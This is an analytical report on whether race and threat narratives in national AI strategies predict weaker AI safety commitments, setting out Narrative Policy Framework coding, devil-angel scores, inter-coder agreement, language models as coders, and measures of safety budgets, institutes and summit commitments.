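# Race and threat narratives in national AI policy, and whether they predict weaker safety commitments

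## The claim and how national safety policy is measured

Governments that publish plans for artificial intelligence (AI) often use a story to explain why the technology deserves public money and attention. A race narrative presents AI as a contest between states in which coming second is a loss. A threat narrative centres on a danger, which may come from a rival state, criminals, companies or AI itself. Both appear in speeches and in national AI strategies, which set out a government's goals for AI, the agencies responsible, their budgets and the rules for developers.

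Many researchers believe that race narratives make AI more dangerous. A testable version of their claim is that governments whose AI policy texts contain a race narrative with a villain later do less on safety, evaluation and international cooperation than governments that use other narratives. "Villain" is a term from the Narrative Policy Framework, a method for coding the characters, plot and moral of a policy text, and it means the character who causes or threatens harm. In a race narrative, the villain is usually a foreign government. The narrative must come before the policy decision to count as predicting it, because an administration that has already decided to deregulate may use a race narrative afterwards to justify that decision.

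### From a warning in 2018 to "mutually assured deregulation"

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made an early and widely noticed version of the claim in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a short paper that shared the best-paper award at its conference. They considered the race narrative and an actual race together, and warned that these might create incentives to cut corners on safety and governance and increase the risk of conflict. They could point to companies competing for a small pool of researchers and to China's announced goal of global leadership, but their claim was a forecast because hardly any government had a record on AI safety to examine when they wrote in 2017. It is still difficult to separate the narrative's effect from that of the rivalry, since a government that cuts corners may be responding to the rivalry itself, which may also produce the narrative.

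*Yellow Techno-Peril*, an article on racial imagery in American talk about China and AI, describes "arms race" language as growing more prominent over five years, despite objections that it polarised debate and undermined safe development.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a legal scholar at Peking University, coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a state must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri takes national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. It would do so only if a lead in AI lasts, if rules slow developers down considerably, and if speed without safeguards leaves the country safer on balance. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Against the assumption that a lead lasts, for instance, Abiri cites figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent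 in thirteen months.

That argument is about whether deregulation works. Whether race talk produces deregulation is a separate question, and Abiri's evidence on it consists of quotations paired with policy decisions. In the United States, President Trump rescinded the previous administration's AI executive order and dismissed its safeguards as "onerous". The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters defended as necessary to avoid losing to China, but it never became law. In China, regulators dropped blanket advance licensing from their 2023 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and the duty to file algorithms with the state. Abiri concedes that the Chinese evidence is more circumstantial, because outsiders must infer motives from public messages and successive drafts.

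Evidence of this kind shows that race talk and deregulation go together in the chosen examples, but not how often one occurs without the other. The article's own material includes cases of race talk without deregulation. In his farewell address of January 2025, President Biden insisted that America, not China, must lead in AI, but he also asked for safeguards. Xi Jinping, addressing the Politburo in April 2025, urged officials to master advanced chips and to prepare for "unprecedented risks and challenges". Abiri also suggests that the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want simple stories. If so, the same interests may be producing both the story and the weak rules, and a government that changed its story might still keep the weak rules.

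### How a rival becomes a reason for fewer rules

The proposed mechanism starts with a rival, which was China when Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race". On this view, whoever reaches advanced AI first gains a lead that others cannot close, so any delay is a loss. Testing, licensing and reporting all take time, so a government that requires them puts its own side at a disadvantage. Cruz concluded that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". By the same reasoning, a state that fears falling behind will not accept international limits unless its rivals accept comparable ones, and Abiri thinks this reduces international agreements to statements of principle.

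Any of these steps can fail. A government may see a rival but think that a few months make no difference. Or it may see delay as a loss but believe that clear rules are no handicap because they speed up adoption. Some Democrats in Congress have said roughly this about guardrails and American leadership.

The mechanism also affects some kinds of safety policy more than others. A duty to test a model before release can delay a product, but a public laboratory that studies models need not. A government can therefore tell the race story and refuse to create new duties while still funding the laboratory. It might even increase that funding if it fears what the villain could do with AI and wants to find out. This makes the claim stronger for legal duties than for budgets.

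*Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a formal model of technology races in which states decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to limit its risks. The state that is behind cuts corners when hostility is high and the leader is close. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A race story told in a country far behind the leaders should therefore predict little, even if hostility is high. Because hostility and capability drive the result, a story could matter only by changing how hostile, or how close, officials believe the rival to be.

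In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn of a race to the bottom on safety practices and the rules that govern them. Yet they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and they advise the United States not to provoke it. Contributors to a Cambridge University essay series, covered in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, likewise think the accuracy of the race framing matters less than its ability to become self-fulfilling. This makes the claim harder to test, because if an American story changes Chinese policy, comparing each government's words with its own later conduct will miss the effect.

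### What counts as safety policy

Official vocabulary is a poor guide to what a government does, so frequent use of the word "safety" in a national strategy should not count as evidence of safety policy. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) mapped how policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China used terms such as "safety" between 2023 and 2025. Their vocabulary converged, but their rules still differed. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure for the state to govern as a whole.

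This report therefore uses "safety policy" to mean only public money for AI safety work, legal duties or state capacity to test AI systems, and international commitments on AI risk. AI safety institutes carry out much of this policy. The term covers government bodies that test advanced AI systems or study their risks, whatever their current names. Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* lists their usual work as evaluating models before and after release, safety research, work on standards and coordination with other countries. Several institutes are concerned about dangers including chemical and biological risks, cybercrime and loss of human control over AI.

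One reader assigned the scores below as an illustration, so a one-point difference between two governments means little. This report keeps the scores separate because a combined index would let a signature that takes little effort offset a budget cut.

### Money

The measure is a government's public spending on AI safety work in one year, and how much that spending has changed since its previous policy period. If no yearly figure exists, the entry is blank.

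Governments seldom announce money in that form. The sums cited in 2024 covered one year for the American institute, five years for the Canadian one and an unstated set-up period for the EU's AI Office. Centre for Future Generations describes the British sum in two ways that imply very different budgets: £100 million secured until 2030, and an initial £100 million with further funding each year. To get a yearly figure, a multi-year total has to be divided by its number of years, which has to be guessed if it is unstated. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), an advocacy piece from the Center for AI Policy, assumed five years for the EU. Announced money has also not necessarily been spent, and it may not be new. The EU sum came out of existing budgets.

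The names of government bodies can also mislead. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes how the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and gave more weight to national security, innovation and competitiveness. A body can drop "safety" from its name without losing any funding, but it may then spend that funding on different risks, so its budget needs to be checked against the work it pays for.

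Raw spending totals favour large countries, so analysts divide them by a measure such as population or public AI spending, and the choice of divisor can decide the ranking. For example, an invented country called Alder has 10 million people, spends €1,000 million of public money a year on AI, and announces €120 million for safety work over six years. Another, Birch, has 60 million people, spends €1,200 million a year on AI, and announces €60 million for safety work over one year.

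| Measure | Alder | Birch | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced total | €120m | €60m | Alder |
| Safety budget per year | 120 ÷ 6 = €20m | €60m | Birch |
| Per million people, per year | 20 ÷ 10 = €2m | 60 ÷ 60 = €1m | Alder |
| Share of public AI spending | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% | 60 ÷ 1,200 = 5% | Birch |

The per-person figure and the share rank Alder and Birch differently because Alder spends €100 per person on AI and Birch only €20. The share is the per-person safety budget divided by the per-person AI budget, which is 2 ÷ 100, or 2%, for Alder and 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, for Birch.

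Dividing safety spending by population makes small countries look more committed than they are, since testing a model costs about the same however many citizens a state has. Measuring safety spending as a share of total AI spending introduces a bias that matters more for this claim. A government that believes it is in a race will probably spend more on AI overall, so its safety share will fall even if its safety budget stays the same, which would seem to confirm the claim. It is safer to report both figures alongside total annual safety spending, and to check whether that total changed.

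The Center for AI Policy's assessment of American institute funding shows how much the choice of divisor matters. It called the funding "middling at best" once annualised, and judged it worse still relative to national investment in AI, where the United States far outspends every other country with an institute. But its investment figures were for private money, so the second comparison is useful for judging whether the state's safety work keeps up with industry but doesn't measure the government's own priorities.

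### Legal duties and the capacity to test

A government may require companies to test their models, or be able to test them itself, so it gets separate scores for legal duties and capacity. The duties score is 0 if no law requires developers of advanced AI to assess or report risks, 1 if they must report or publish what they do, and 2 if they must assess and reduce serious risks and an authority can enforce this. The capacity score is 0 if the government has no working AI safety body, 1 if it has one that does research or writes standards, and 2 if it has one that tests leading models.

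A single number would misrepresent Britain's safety policy, which combines high testing capacity with no legal duty on companies to share their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the country's AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, but adds that the institute has no legal power to demand access. According to Wählisch, an institute that depends on a company's cooperation has a reason to soften its criticism, and it cannot necessarily make the company delay a release or strengthen its safeguards. The EU started with binding law, which its AI Office enforces, but Centre for Future Generations complained that more than 100 days after its launch in 2024, the office still had no head for its AI safety unit and no chief scientist.

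Timing can distort these scores. A law may be in force before its main duties apply, and a government may have decided to create an institute but not yet set it up. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create one, but in September its location and much of its mandate were still undecided. The institute scores zero for capacity until it starts work.

### International commitments

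A government scores 0 if it stays outside an agreement, 1 if it signs a general statement, 2 if it makes a specific commitment or takes part in continuing joint work, and 3 if it accepts a binding obligation. The scores are based mainly on a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023.

| Summit | Text | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on AI safety | Signed | Signed | Signed |
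| Seoul, May 2024 | Statement of intent on safety science | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on AI impact | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the EU had agreed at Bletchley Park that governments needed to face the risks of advanced AI together. A smaller group backed the Seoul statement: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Participants in Seoul also promised to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities would pose severe risks, and the Centre for Future Generations expected the Paris summit to confirm them. A promise with a date is more useful than a general statement because anyone can check whether it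 was kept. But the main Paris declaration was about open, inclusive and sustainable AI, and *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025) reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign it.

A year later both signed in New Delhi. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations at the adoption, and Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the total at 91 after latecomers joined. This is the most signatures in the series, but the text that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted commits signatories to very little. They "take note" of voluntary frameworks and recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" on security, and the word "safety" does not appear. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps*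 (2026) found no concrete commitments. The same American administration refused the previous declaration and signed this one, but because signing required so little, it is weak evidence that the administration's view of AI risk had changed.

Joint technical work is better evidence of cooperation, because it takes staff and time. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began in San Francisco in November 2024, building on the Seoul statement, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.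 The new name also dropped the word "safety", but the joint work continued. All ten members were still listed in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The United States has thus remained a member after renaming its institute and refusing to sign in Paris, which a record of summit signatures would not show. Neither China nor India is on the founding or current membership list, although Wählisch counts India among the countries with an institute. A score based on membership alone would miss any cooperation by either country through other channels, including direct talks between governments.

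## How the Narrative Policy Framework codes a policy text

Testing the claim also requires describing a government's story in a way that other readers can check. Two readers may both call a speech "alarmist" but mean different things. The Narrative Policy Framework (NPF) reduces this ambiguity by dividing a policy text into parts that readers can identify and count.

Michael Jones and Mark McBeth named the framework in 2010. Shanahan, Jones and colleagues, in *The Narrative Policy Framework*, trace its origins to a dispute over a 1999 collection of policy theories. Critics complained that the book left out scholars who study how stories and shared meanings shape policy. The other camp wanted theories with clear concepts and predictions that evidence could refute. Jones and McBeth tried to satisfy both sides by accepting that stories shape how people understand policy and proposing to measure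 those stories.

### Elements, levels and strategies

A text needs only one character and a reference to a public policy to count as a policy narrative. A sentence promising that the government will fund AI research to help patients would pass. A fuller narrative has four elements:

- The setting is the background, such as laws, geography, economic conditions and evidence.
- The characters are heroes, who offer a solution, villains, who cause or threaten harm, and victims, who suffer it.
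- The plot connects the characters in time and place, often with a beginning, a middle and an end.
- The moral is the policy that the story recommends.

The same fact can contribute to different narrative elements in different texts. A shortage of advanced chips is part of the setting if a strategy merely mentions it, but if the strategy blames a foreign government for cutting off the supply, that government is a villain.

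Researchers use the framework at three levels. At the micro level, they study how stories affect individuals, usually through experiments. At the meso level, they study the stories that governments, parties and interest groups tell in a policy dispute, usually by coding documents. At the macro level, they study stories, such as the belief that progress is good, that are so widely shared they shape whole institutions. Coding a national AI strategy is meso-level work, and it cannot show whether the strategy changed anyone's mind.

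The framework also describes three narrative strategies, which are ways of arranging a story to influence policy. One concerns the scope of conflict. People who think they are losing try to draw others into the dispute, typically by saying that a policy will harm many people and benefit few, while those who think they are winning try to keep the dispute small. In a fight over a wind farm off Cape Cod, Massachusetts, the losing side described harm to many and benefit to few 88 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the winning side.

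Another strategy is to choose a causal mechanism, which assigns blame. The framework borrows four types of mechanism from the political scientist Deborah Stone. The examples in this table are invented.

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Someone means to cause it | A foreign government uses AI to attack a power grid |
| Inadvertent | Someone acts on purpose but does not intend the harm | A company releases a useful model that also helps fraudsters |
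| Accidental | It happens by chance | A flood knocks out a hospital's AI system |
| Mechanical | A machine or system works as designed and causes harm | An AI system pursues a badly chosen goal |

A story with an intentional villain is simple but not always more persuasive. *Sanctuary Cities, Focusing Events, and the Solidarity Shift* (Smith-Walter, Fritz and O'Doherty, 2022) cites a study on restoring bison to public land in which stories of intentional harm were more persuasive, and a study on campaign finance in which stories of mechanical harm were.

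The remaining strategy is the devil-angel shift, the balance between villains and heroes in a story. Researchers use it more than the other two, partly because it lets them score a story numerically.

### The devil-angel score

In 1987 Paul Sabatier and two colleagues gave the name "devil shift" to a habit of political opponents, who tend to see each other as more malicious and more powerful than they really are. NPF researchers turned the idea into a count of characters and gave the name "angel shift" to its opposite, a story dominated by heroes. With H for the number of heroes and V for the number of villains, the score is:

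(H − V) / (H + V)

The score runs from −1, when a text has villains but no heroes, to +1, when it has heroes but no villains. A text with neither has no score, because the formula would divide by zero. The score depends only on the proportion of heroes to villains, so a text with no heroes gets −1 whether it has one villain or ten.

The score is easier to interpret when converted to the villains' share of all heroes and villains, which is (1 − score) / 2. In 2018, McBeth and Donna Lybecker applied the measure to stories about sanctuary cities, American jurisdictions that limit their cooperation with federal deportation efforts. Stories on the right-wing site Breitbart News scored −0.608 and Republican speeches in the House of Representatives scored −0.593, so the villains' share was about 80 percent in both.

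Smith-Walter and colleagues coded a different set of documents on the same subject. Opponents of sanctuary cities averaged −0.495, so about 75 percent of their heroes and villains were villains. Supporters averaged −0.075, or 54 percent villains. Calling a text "villain-heavy" because it scores slightly below zero would therefore be misleading, since its heroes and villains are close to evenly balanced.

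Comparing scores between studies is risky because researchers have used different formulas under the same name. *An Angel on the Wind*, the 2013 article on the Cape Cod dispute, misprinted its formula so that it counted a hero only when the narrator was the hero, and a villain only when the villain was an opponent. The original calculation had included all heroes. Tanya Heikkila and two colleagues checked with Elizabeth Shanahan, the article's lead author, and published a correction in 2014. Most later studies followed the correction, but some used the narrower count and divided it by the total number of characters, including victims.

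In an invented example, a speaker refers to heroes, villains and victims five times each. Two of the hero references are to the speaker's own government, and four of the villain references are to the speaker's opponents.

| Version | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected in 2014 | (5 − 5) / (5 + 5) | 0 |
| As printed in 2013 | (2 − 4) / (5 + 5) | −0.20 |
| Narrow count over all characters | (2 − 4) / (5 + 5 + 5) | −0.13 |

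The speech is perfectly balanced under the corrected formula, but shows a devil shift under the other two. Converting between these scores requires the original counts, which articles don't always report. All the scores for governments below use the corrected formula.

### Counting the victims

The devil-angel score ignores victims, although a story about a danger usually needs someone to be in danger. Smith-Walter and colleagues proposed a companion measure, the solidarity shift. With VI for the number of victims, it is:

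(VI − (H + V)) / (VI + (H + V))

The solidarity shift ranges from −1, when no character is a victim, to +1, when every character is. An earlier measure, the "impotent shift", counted only narrators who present themselves as victims. Counting all victims works better for AI strategies, which may contain warnings of harm to workers, children or the whole country.

The formula is sound, but the first published results are a poor benchmark because the scores don't match the character counts in the same chapter. The reported average scores are 0.506 for supporters of sanctuary cities and 0.609 for opponents, which would mean that about 75 and 80 percent of the characters were victims. But the chapter also gives an average of 4.63 victims and 4.94 heroes and villains in each supporter's story, and 2.44 victims and 6.97 heroes and villains in each opponent's. By those counts, victims were 48 percent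 of the supporters' characters and 26 percent of the opponents'. Averaging the scores of separate documents can give a somewhat different result from scoring the average counts, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large, especially since the order of the two sides also reverses.

### Whether two readers would agree

A count is only useful if different readers get roughly the same one. Simple percentage agreement overstates this, because two readers who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time without reading carefully. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for it:

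alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually treat an alpha above 0.8 as adequate and draw only tentative conclusions from one between 0.67 and 0.8 (Schlaufer, Kuenzler and colleagues, 2022, *The Narrative Policy Framework*).

Alpha's correction for chance agreement can sharply lower the score for rare characters. In the sanctuary study, the coders made 492 decisions about whether veterans appeared in a given role, three for each of 164 documents. They agreed on all but one, or 99.8 percent, but alpha was only 0.666. Veterans appeared so rarely that chance would have produced disagreement in only about 0.6 percent of decisions. The observed rate was about 0.2 percent, a third of that, and alpha is 1 minus this ratio. For undocumented immigrants, a much more common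 character, alpha was 0.946 despite nine disagreements.

Heroes and villains are harder to code when readers must also decide who the main ones are. In *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, Otmakhova and Frermann (2025) had four people identify the main characters in 100 American news articles on climate change. Agreement (alpha) was 0.81 for victims, 0.76 for heroes and 0.67 for villains. Only the figure for victims comfortably meets the usual cut-offs. Readers agreed least on villains, the characters that matter most to the claim about race narratives.

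The same actor may be a hero in one story and a villain in another, as Wolton, Crow and Heikkila (2022) point out in *Stepping Forward*, so coders cannot assign roles from a list of names. Readers also bring their own knowledge to a text. In *Applying the Character-Role Narrative Framework with LLMs to Investigate Environmental Narratives*, Grasso, Locci and Stede (2025) found that one of their two annotators had marked fossil fuel companies as villains where the text did not clearly present them that way. Someone who follows the news about China and the United States could easily make the same mistake when coding an AI strategy.

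### Language models as coders

Large language models could read far more documents than a team of people, and could provide a second opinion where only one person has coded a text. Studies usually report their accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that it found. A perfect score is 1. F1 and alpha are different scales, so an F1 of 0.67 is not equivalent to an alpha of 0.67.

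Otmakhova and Frermann used six models to identify the main hero, villain and victim in each climate article, choosing from ten types of actor. The best F1 scores were about 0.36 for heroes, 0.53 for villains and 0.47 for victims. These beat the score from always guessing the most common type, which was 0.14 or less, but no model came close to the human coders. The weaker models defaulted to stereotypes, repeatedly labelling environmental activists as heroes and pollution as the villain, although the articles rarely cast them in those roles.

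Grasso and colleagues had two people and several models mark every character in 300 tweets and 150 paragraphs from the editorials of *Nature* and *Science*. The two people agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.76 on the tweets and 0.84 on the editorials. The best model, GPT-4, reached 0.65 and 0.70. It marked too many villains in the tweets, 210 compared with the two people's 112 and 166. In the editorials it marked 280, and the people marked 285 and 290. This is mildly encouraging because editorials are closer than tweets to government strategies in length and tone, but similar totals do not mean that the model and the people chose the same villains.

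*What's the Story?*, a study from Delft University of Technology, tested models using the NPF itself. The models gave consistent results across repeated runs and did better with fewer categories, but they remained inadequate compared with manual coding. *Applying Large Language Models to Characterize Public Narratives* (Poole-Dayan, Kessler and colleagues, 2025) reported a much better average F1 of 0.80 against experts, but it used a framework for training community organisers that has no heroes or villains. Its model did less well on urgency and on the "nightmare", the future if nobody acts, both of which are common in threat narratives.

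*Can Large Language Models Facilitate Qualitative Political Narrative Analysis?* (Stephens, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models' analyses of the European Union's State of the Union speeches with those of expert scholars. In wording and meaning, the models' analyses were about as similar to the scholars' as the scholars' were to each other. But closer reading showed that the models made factual errors and had trouble with less prominent parts of the story.

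Most of these results come from models that newer ones have replaced. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on texts from 14 political science studies. Three doctoral students coded the same texts from the same instructions. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The texts that people disagreed on also tended to be the ones that models disagreed on, and a clearer codebook increased agreement among both. The tasks were yes-or-no questions, which are easier than finding every villain in a speech. But one deliberately hard question, whether a text presents climate change as a security issue, is close to the subject of this report.

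Dismissing current models as coders because of the 2025 scores would therefore be unreasonable. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models and sending the texts they disagree on to human readers. That would be a sensible check on the government scores below, which come from a single reader and have no alpha.

### The coding rule

The same rule applies to every government:

1. Read the whole opening section of a strategy, or the whole of a speech.
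2. List the heroes, villains and victims. Count each distinct actor once per role, however often the text mentions it.
3. Label each villain as a rival state, regulators, companies, criminals or AI itself.
4. Record whether the text has a race plot, meaning the contest between states found in a race narrative.
5. Record the moral.
6. Calculate the devil-angel score from the heroes and villains.

A strategy's opening usually explains why the government is acting. Later chapters tend to assign tasks to ministries and agencies, and counting each of these bodies as a hero would push almost any strategy's score towards +1. Coding only the opening avoids this, but it leaves a short text with few characters, so each one has a large effect on the score.

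Counting distinct actors prevents a speech's villain count from rising simply because the speaker repeats a name. Smith-Walter and colleagues similarly recorded whether each character was present in a role. Heikkila and colleagues described their measure in terms of references, so their scores are not directly comparable with those below.

Wolton and colleagues distinguish villains, who do harm or take the blame for it, from opponents, who only hold a different position and usually attract milder language. Similarly, a strategy casts a foreign country as a villain only if it blames that country for a harm or presents it as a threat. Describing the country as a competitor or listing it among the leaders in AI is not enough.

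The following passage is from an imaginary strategy by Alder, which is worried about its neighbour Birch:

> The country that leads in AI will set the terms for everyone else. Birch is spending billions to take that lead, and if it succeeds, our workers will depend on machines built to spy on them. Regulators at home have held up new data centres for years. Criminals are using AI to rob our pensioners. This government will cut the wait for permits, and Alder's engineers will build faster than anyone.

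| Item | Code |
|---|---|
| Heroes | The government; Alder's engineers |
| Villains | Birch (rival state); regulators; criminals |
| Victims | Workers; pensioners |
| Race plot | Yes |
| Moral | Faster permits for data centres |
| Devil-angel score | (2 − 3) / (2 + 3) = −0.2 |

Another careful reader might treat the slow permits as part of the setting, since the passage criticises a delay more than it attacks anyone. Without the regulators, there would be two heroes and two villains, and the score would be 0. Or the reader might keep the regulators as villains but see the engineers as people carrying out the government's plan rather than heroes in their own right. That would give one hero, three villains and a score of −0.5. Each reading changes one decision about one actor, yet the two scores are a quarter of the scale apart, so small differences between governments' scores mean very little.

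The race plot is also a weak point in the rule. Policy & Politics' *A systematic review of the Narrative Policy Framework* (2025) reports that researchers code characters consistently but use plot much less. There is no standard code for a race plot, and no earlier study has shown how well readers agree when applying this one. The framework is also rarely used to compare countries. Schlaufer and colleagues found 124 empirical studies that used it, and only seven covered several countries. Of the 106 on a single country, 74 were about the United States.

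### Why race plots and villains need separate codes

Alder's opposition party might publish its own strategy:

> Advanced AI systems could escape the control of the people who build them. Companies are releasing them with hardly any testing, and criminals are using them to rob our pensioners. A new government, with the help of Alder's scientists, will test every powerful system before release.

This passage's two heroes are the new government and the scientists, and its three villains are AI itself, companies and criminals. The devil-angel score is again −0.2. But the passage does not describe a race, and its moral is a new safety duty, not faster building as in the first passage. A study that used only that score would classify the two strategies as the same kind of story.

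Knowing the type of villain solves part of this problem, because a villain need not be a person or a government. Otmakhova and Frermann used a model to code 42 addresses by national leaders at the start of the COVID-19 crisis. The villain was consistently the pandemic, and all the addresses promoted ways to resolve the crisis. A story with AI as the villain could similarly support public safety work.

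The race plot still needs its own code, because the same villain can lead to different policies with and without a race:

| Villain | A moral that fits a race plot | A moral that fits without one |
|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Remove rules that slow our companies | Test models for uses in weapons and cyberattacks |
| AI itself | Reach advanced AI first, so that careful people control it | Test more before release and seek international limits |
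| Regulators | Remove rules before a rival overtakes us | Remove rules to create jobs |

The claim about race narratives mainly concerns the top row. If the claim is right, governments whose texts combine a race plot with a rival-state villain should later do less on safety than governments that fear the same rival but do not describe a race. Coding both kinds of text as "threatening" would hide that difference.

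Regulators are a special case among villains because a government that blames them for holding the country back comes close to announcing that it will loosen the rules. Its story may only justify a decision it has already made. Alder's government cast both Birch and the regulators as villains, and its text doesn't show which mattered more. Governments that fear a rival state without blaming their own regulators are more informative cases.

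### Two objections to the score

The score takes no account of power. In Alder's strategy, Birch and a gang of fraudsters count equally, although a government would presumably do much more to stop a hostile state. Heikkila and colleagues raised this problem when they corrected the formula. They thought even the corrected version might be too blunt, because the devil shift originally meant seeing opponents as more powerful, as well as more wicked, than they are. Melissa Merry, who studies the American gun debate, later proposed classifying characters as weak or powerful.

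Recording the villain's type helps a little, since rival states are generally stronger than criminals, but it does not show how strong the text makes the villain seem. A strategy that describes a rival as catching up gets the same code as one that describes it as almost unstoppable. The score also does not measure exaggeration, which was the point of the 1987 idea. If Birch really is building machines to spy on people, a strategy that accurately reports this gets the same low score as it would if the government had made it up.

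The other objection is that the evidence is mixed for a prediction often attached to the score, that losing sides use villains and winning sides use heroes. If this held for AI, one could tell from a government's score whether it thought it was ahead or behind. The Cape Cod study and a study of Swiss school policy supported the prediction. But according to Shanahan and colleagues, two other studies found no such link, and in a third the winning side used the devil shift. A later study of fracking policy in four New York counties did not support the prediction either.

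Smith-Walter and colleagues could compare stories from before and after one side won. In January 2017 President Trump signed an order against sanctuary cities, and the average number of villains in stories by the cities' opponents fell from 5.54 to 2.90. Their devil-angel score did not change significantly, because the stories also had fewer characters altogether. Only ten of these stories came after the order, so the study could have missed a modest change. The supporters' score did not change significantly either. Both before and after the order, the two sides' scores differed according to the policy they wanted.

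The kind of text may also matter. One study of the American gun debate found that the National Rifle Association relied more on villains than the Brady Campaign, a gun control group. Merry found the reverse in 10,000 tweets, although the difference between the two groups' devil-angel scores was small. A leader's speech and a ministry's strategy may differ for similar reasons, even when the same government produces both. Comparing speeches with speeches and strategies with strategies is therefore safer. A low devil-angel score is also not good evidence that a government believes it is losing.

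## Earlier comparisons of national AI strategies

Guenduez and Mettler (2023), in *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence*, used the Narrative Policy Framework (NPF) and topic modelling to study the AI policies of 33 countries. Topic modelling software finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents. For example, "hospital", "patient" and "diagnosis" might form one set, and "chips", "investment" and "start-ups" another. The software estimates how much of each document belongs to each set, and a researcher reads the sets and names them.

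Guenduez and Mettler found six common narratives, whose prominence varied between countries and over time. They also identified three roles that governments claim for themselves: enabler, leader and regulator. Another version of their abstract adds a fourth, user.

An enabler or a leader is roughly what the NPF calls a hero. But these roles describe the government telling the story, not whom it blames. Identifying whom it blames requires a person to read the text, because topic modelling alone cannot distinguish "Birch threatens our supply of chips" from "Birch protects our supply of chips", which contain almost the same words.

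*Policy and Regulation Narratives of Artificial Intelligence* (Richet, Dutot and colleagues, 2024) uses computational text analysis on a larger sample of 936 policies from 70 countries and regions. The sample averages about 13 policies per country or region, so it covers far more than flagship strategies. The researchers found three dimensions in how governments talk about AI and derived three "symbolic strategic orientations" from them. Like Guenduez and Mettler, they described what governments write but did not test whether it predicts later spending, laws or treaties.

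### A race that almost everyone describes

Researchers who read national AI strategies closely find the language of competition in almost all of them. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, read 14 official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found very similar narratives. Governments first present AI as inevitable, then argue that international competition makes it necessary to push ahead, and finally use uncertainty about the future to explain why leaders must step in. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this is not quite consistent, because leaders can do little to steer something that nobody can stop.

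Some of the competitive language was blunt. The German government's high-tech strategy claimed that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". China's 2017 plan called AI "a new focus of international competition". The US Department of Defense warned that failing to adopt AI would weaken alliances and lower living standards.

Yet the four governments wanted different things from AI. Germany wanted to use it in manufacturing, within limits set by constitutional values. France promised a humanist AI for medicine and cleaner transport. The first Trump administration wanted to remove barriers to American industry, and the Chinese government saw AI as a tool for monitoring society and keeping it stable. If all four told much the same competitive story, that story cannot explain these differences, which counts against the simplest version of the claim about race narratives. A villain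 that appears in only some of the texts might still explain them, but Bareis and Katzenbach did not code villains.

Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, found a similar pattern across Europe. They read 22 strategies from 21 countries, published between September 2017 and February 2020, for the emotions their wording might stir. The strategies repeatedly paired fear with hope. The fears included mass unemployment, biased software, loss of privacy, and being left behind while others won what the Czech government called the "global race for technological dominance".

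Most of the examples they quote of this last fear have no foreign villain. The Belgian strategy blames Belgium, which "as a whole has failed to follow suit" although individual Belgians have long been important in the field. The Spanish government called its country's past investment in technology insufficient. Under the coding rule used here, passages like these could have a race plot but would have no rival-state villain. Counting race words alone would group Belgium with a government that accuses China of threatening it.

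Bucher and colleagues also used software to rate each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. Most sentences were neutral or positive. The negative ones came early in Iceland's strategy and were spread throughout Belgium's and Austria's, while Germany's strategy became more emotional towards the end. A rule that codes only a strategy's opening section would therefore catch Iceland's warnings but could miss Germany's. This problem is limited, because a negative sentence does not always contain a villain. A sentence about a disease that AI might help to cure could also be rated negative.

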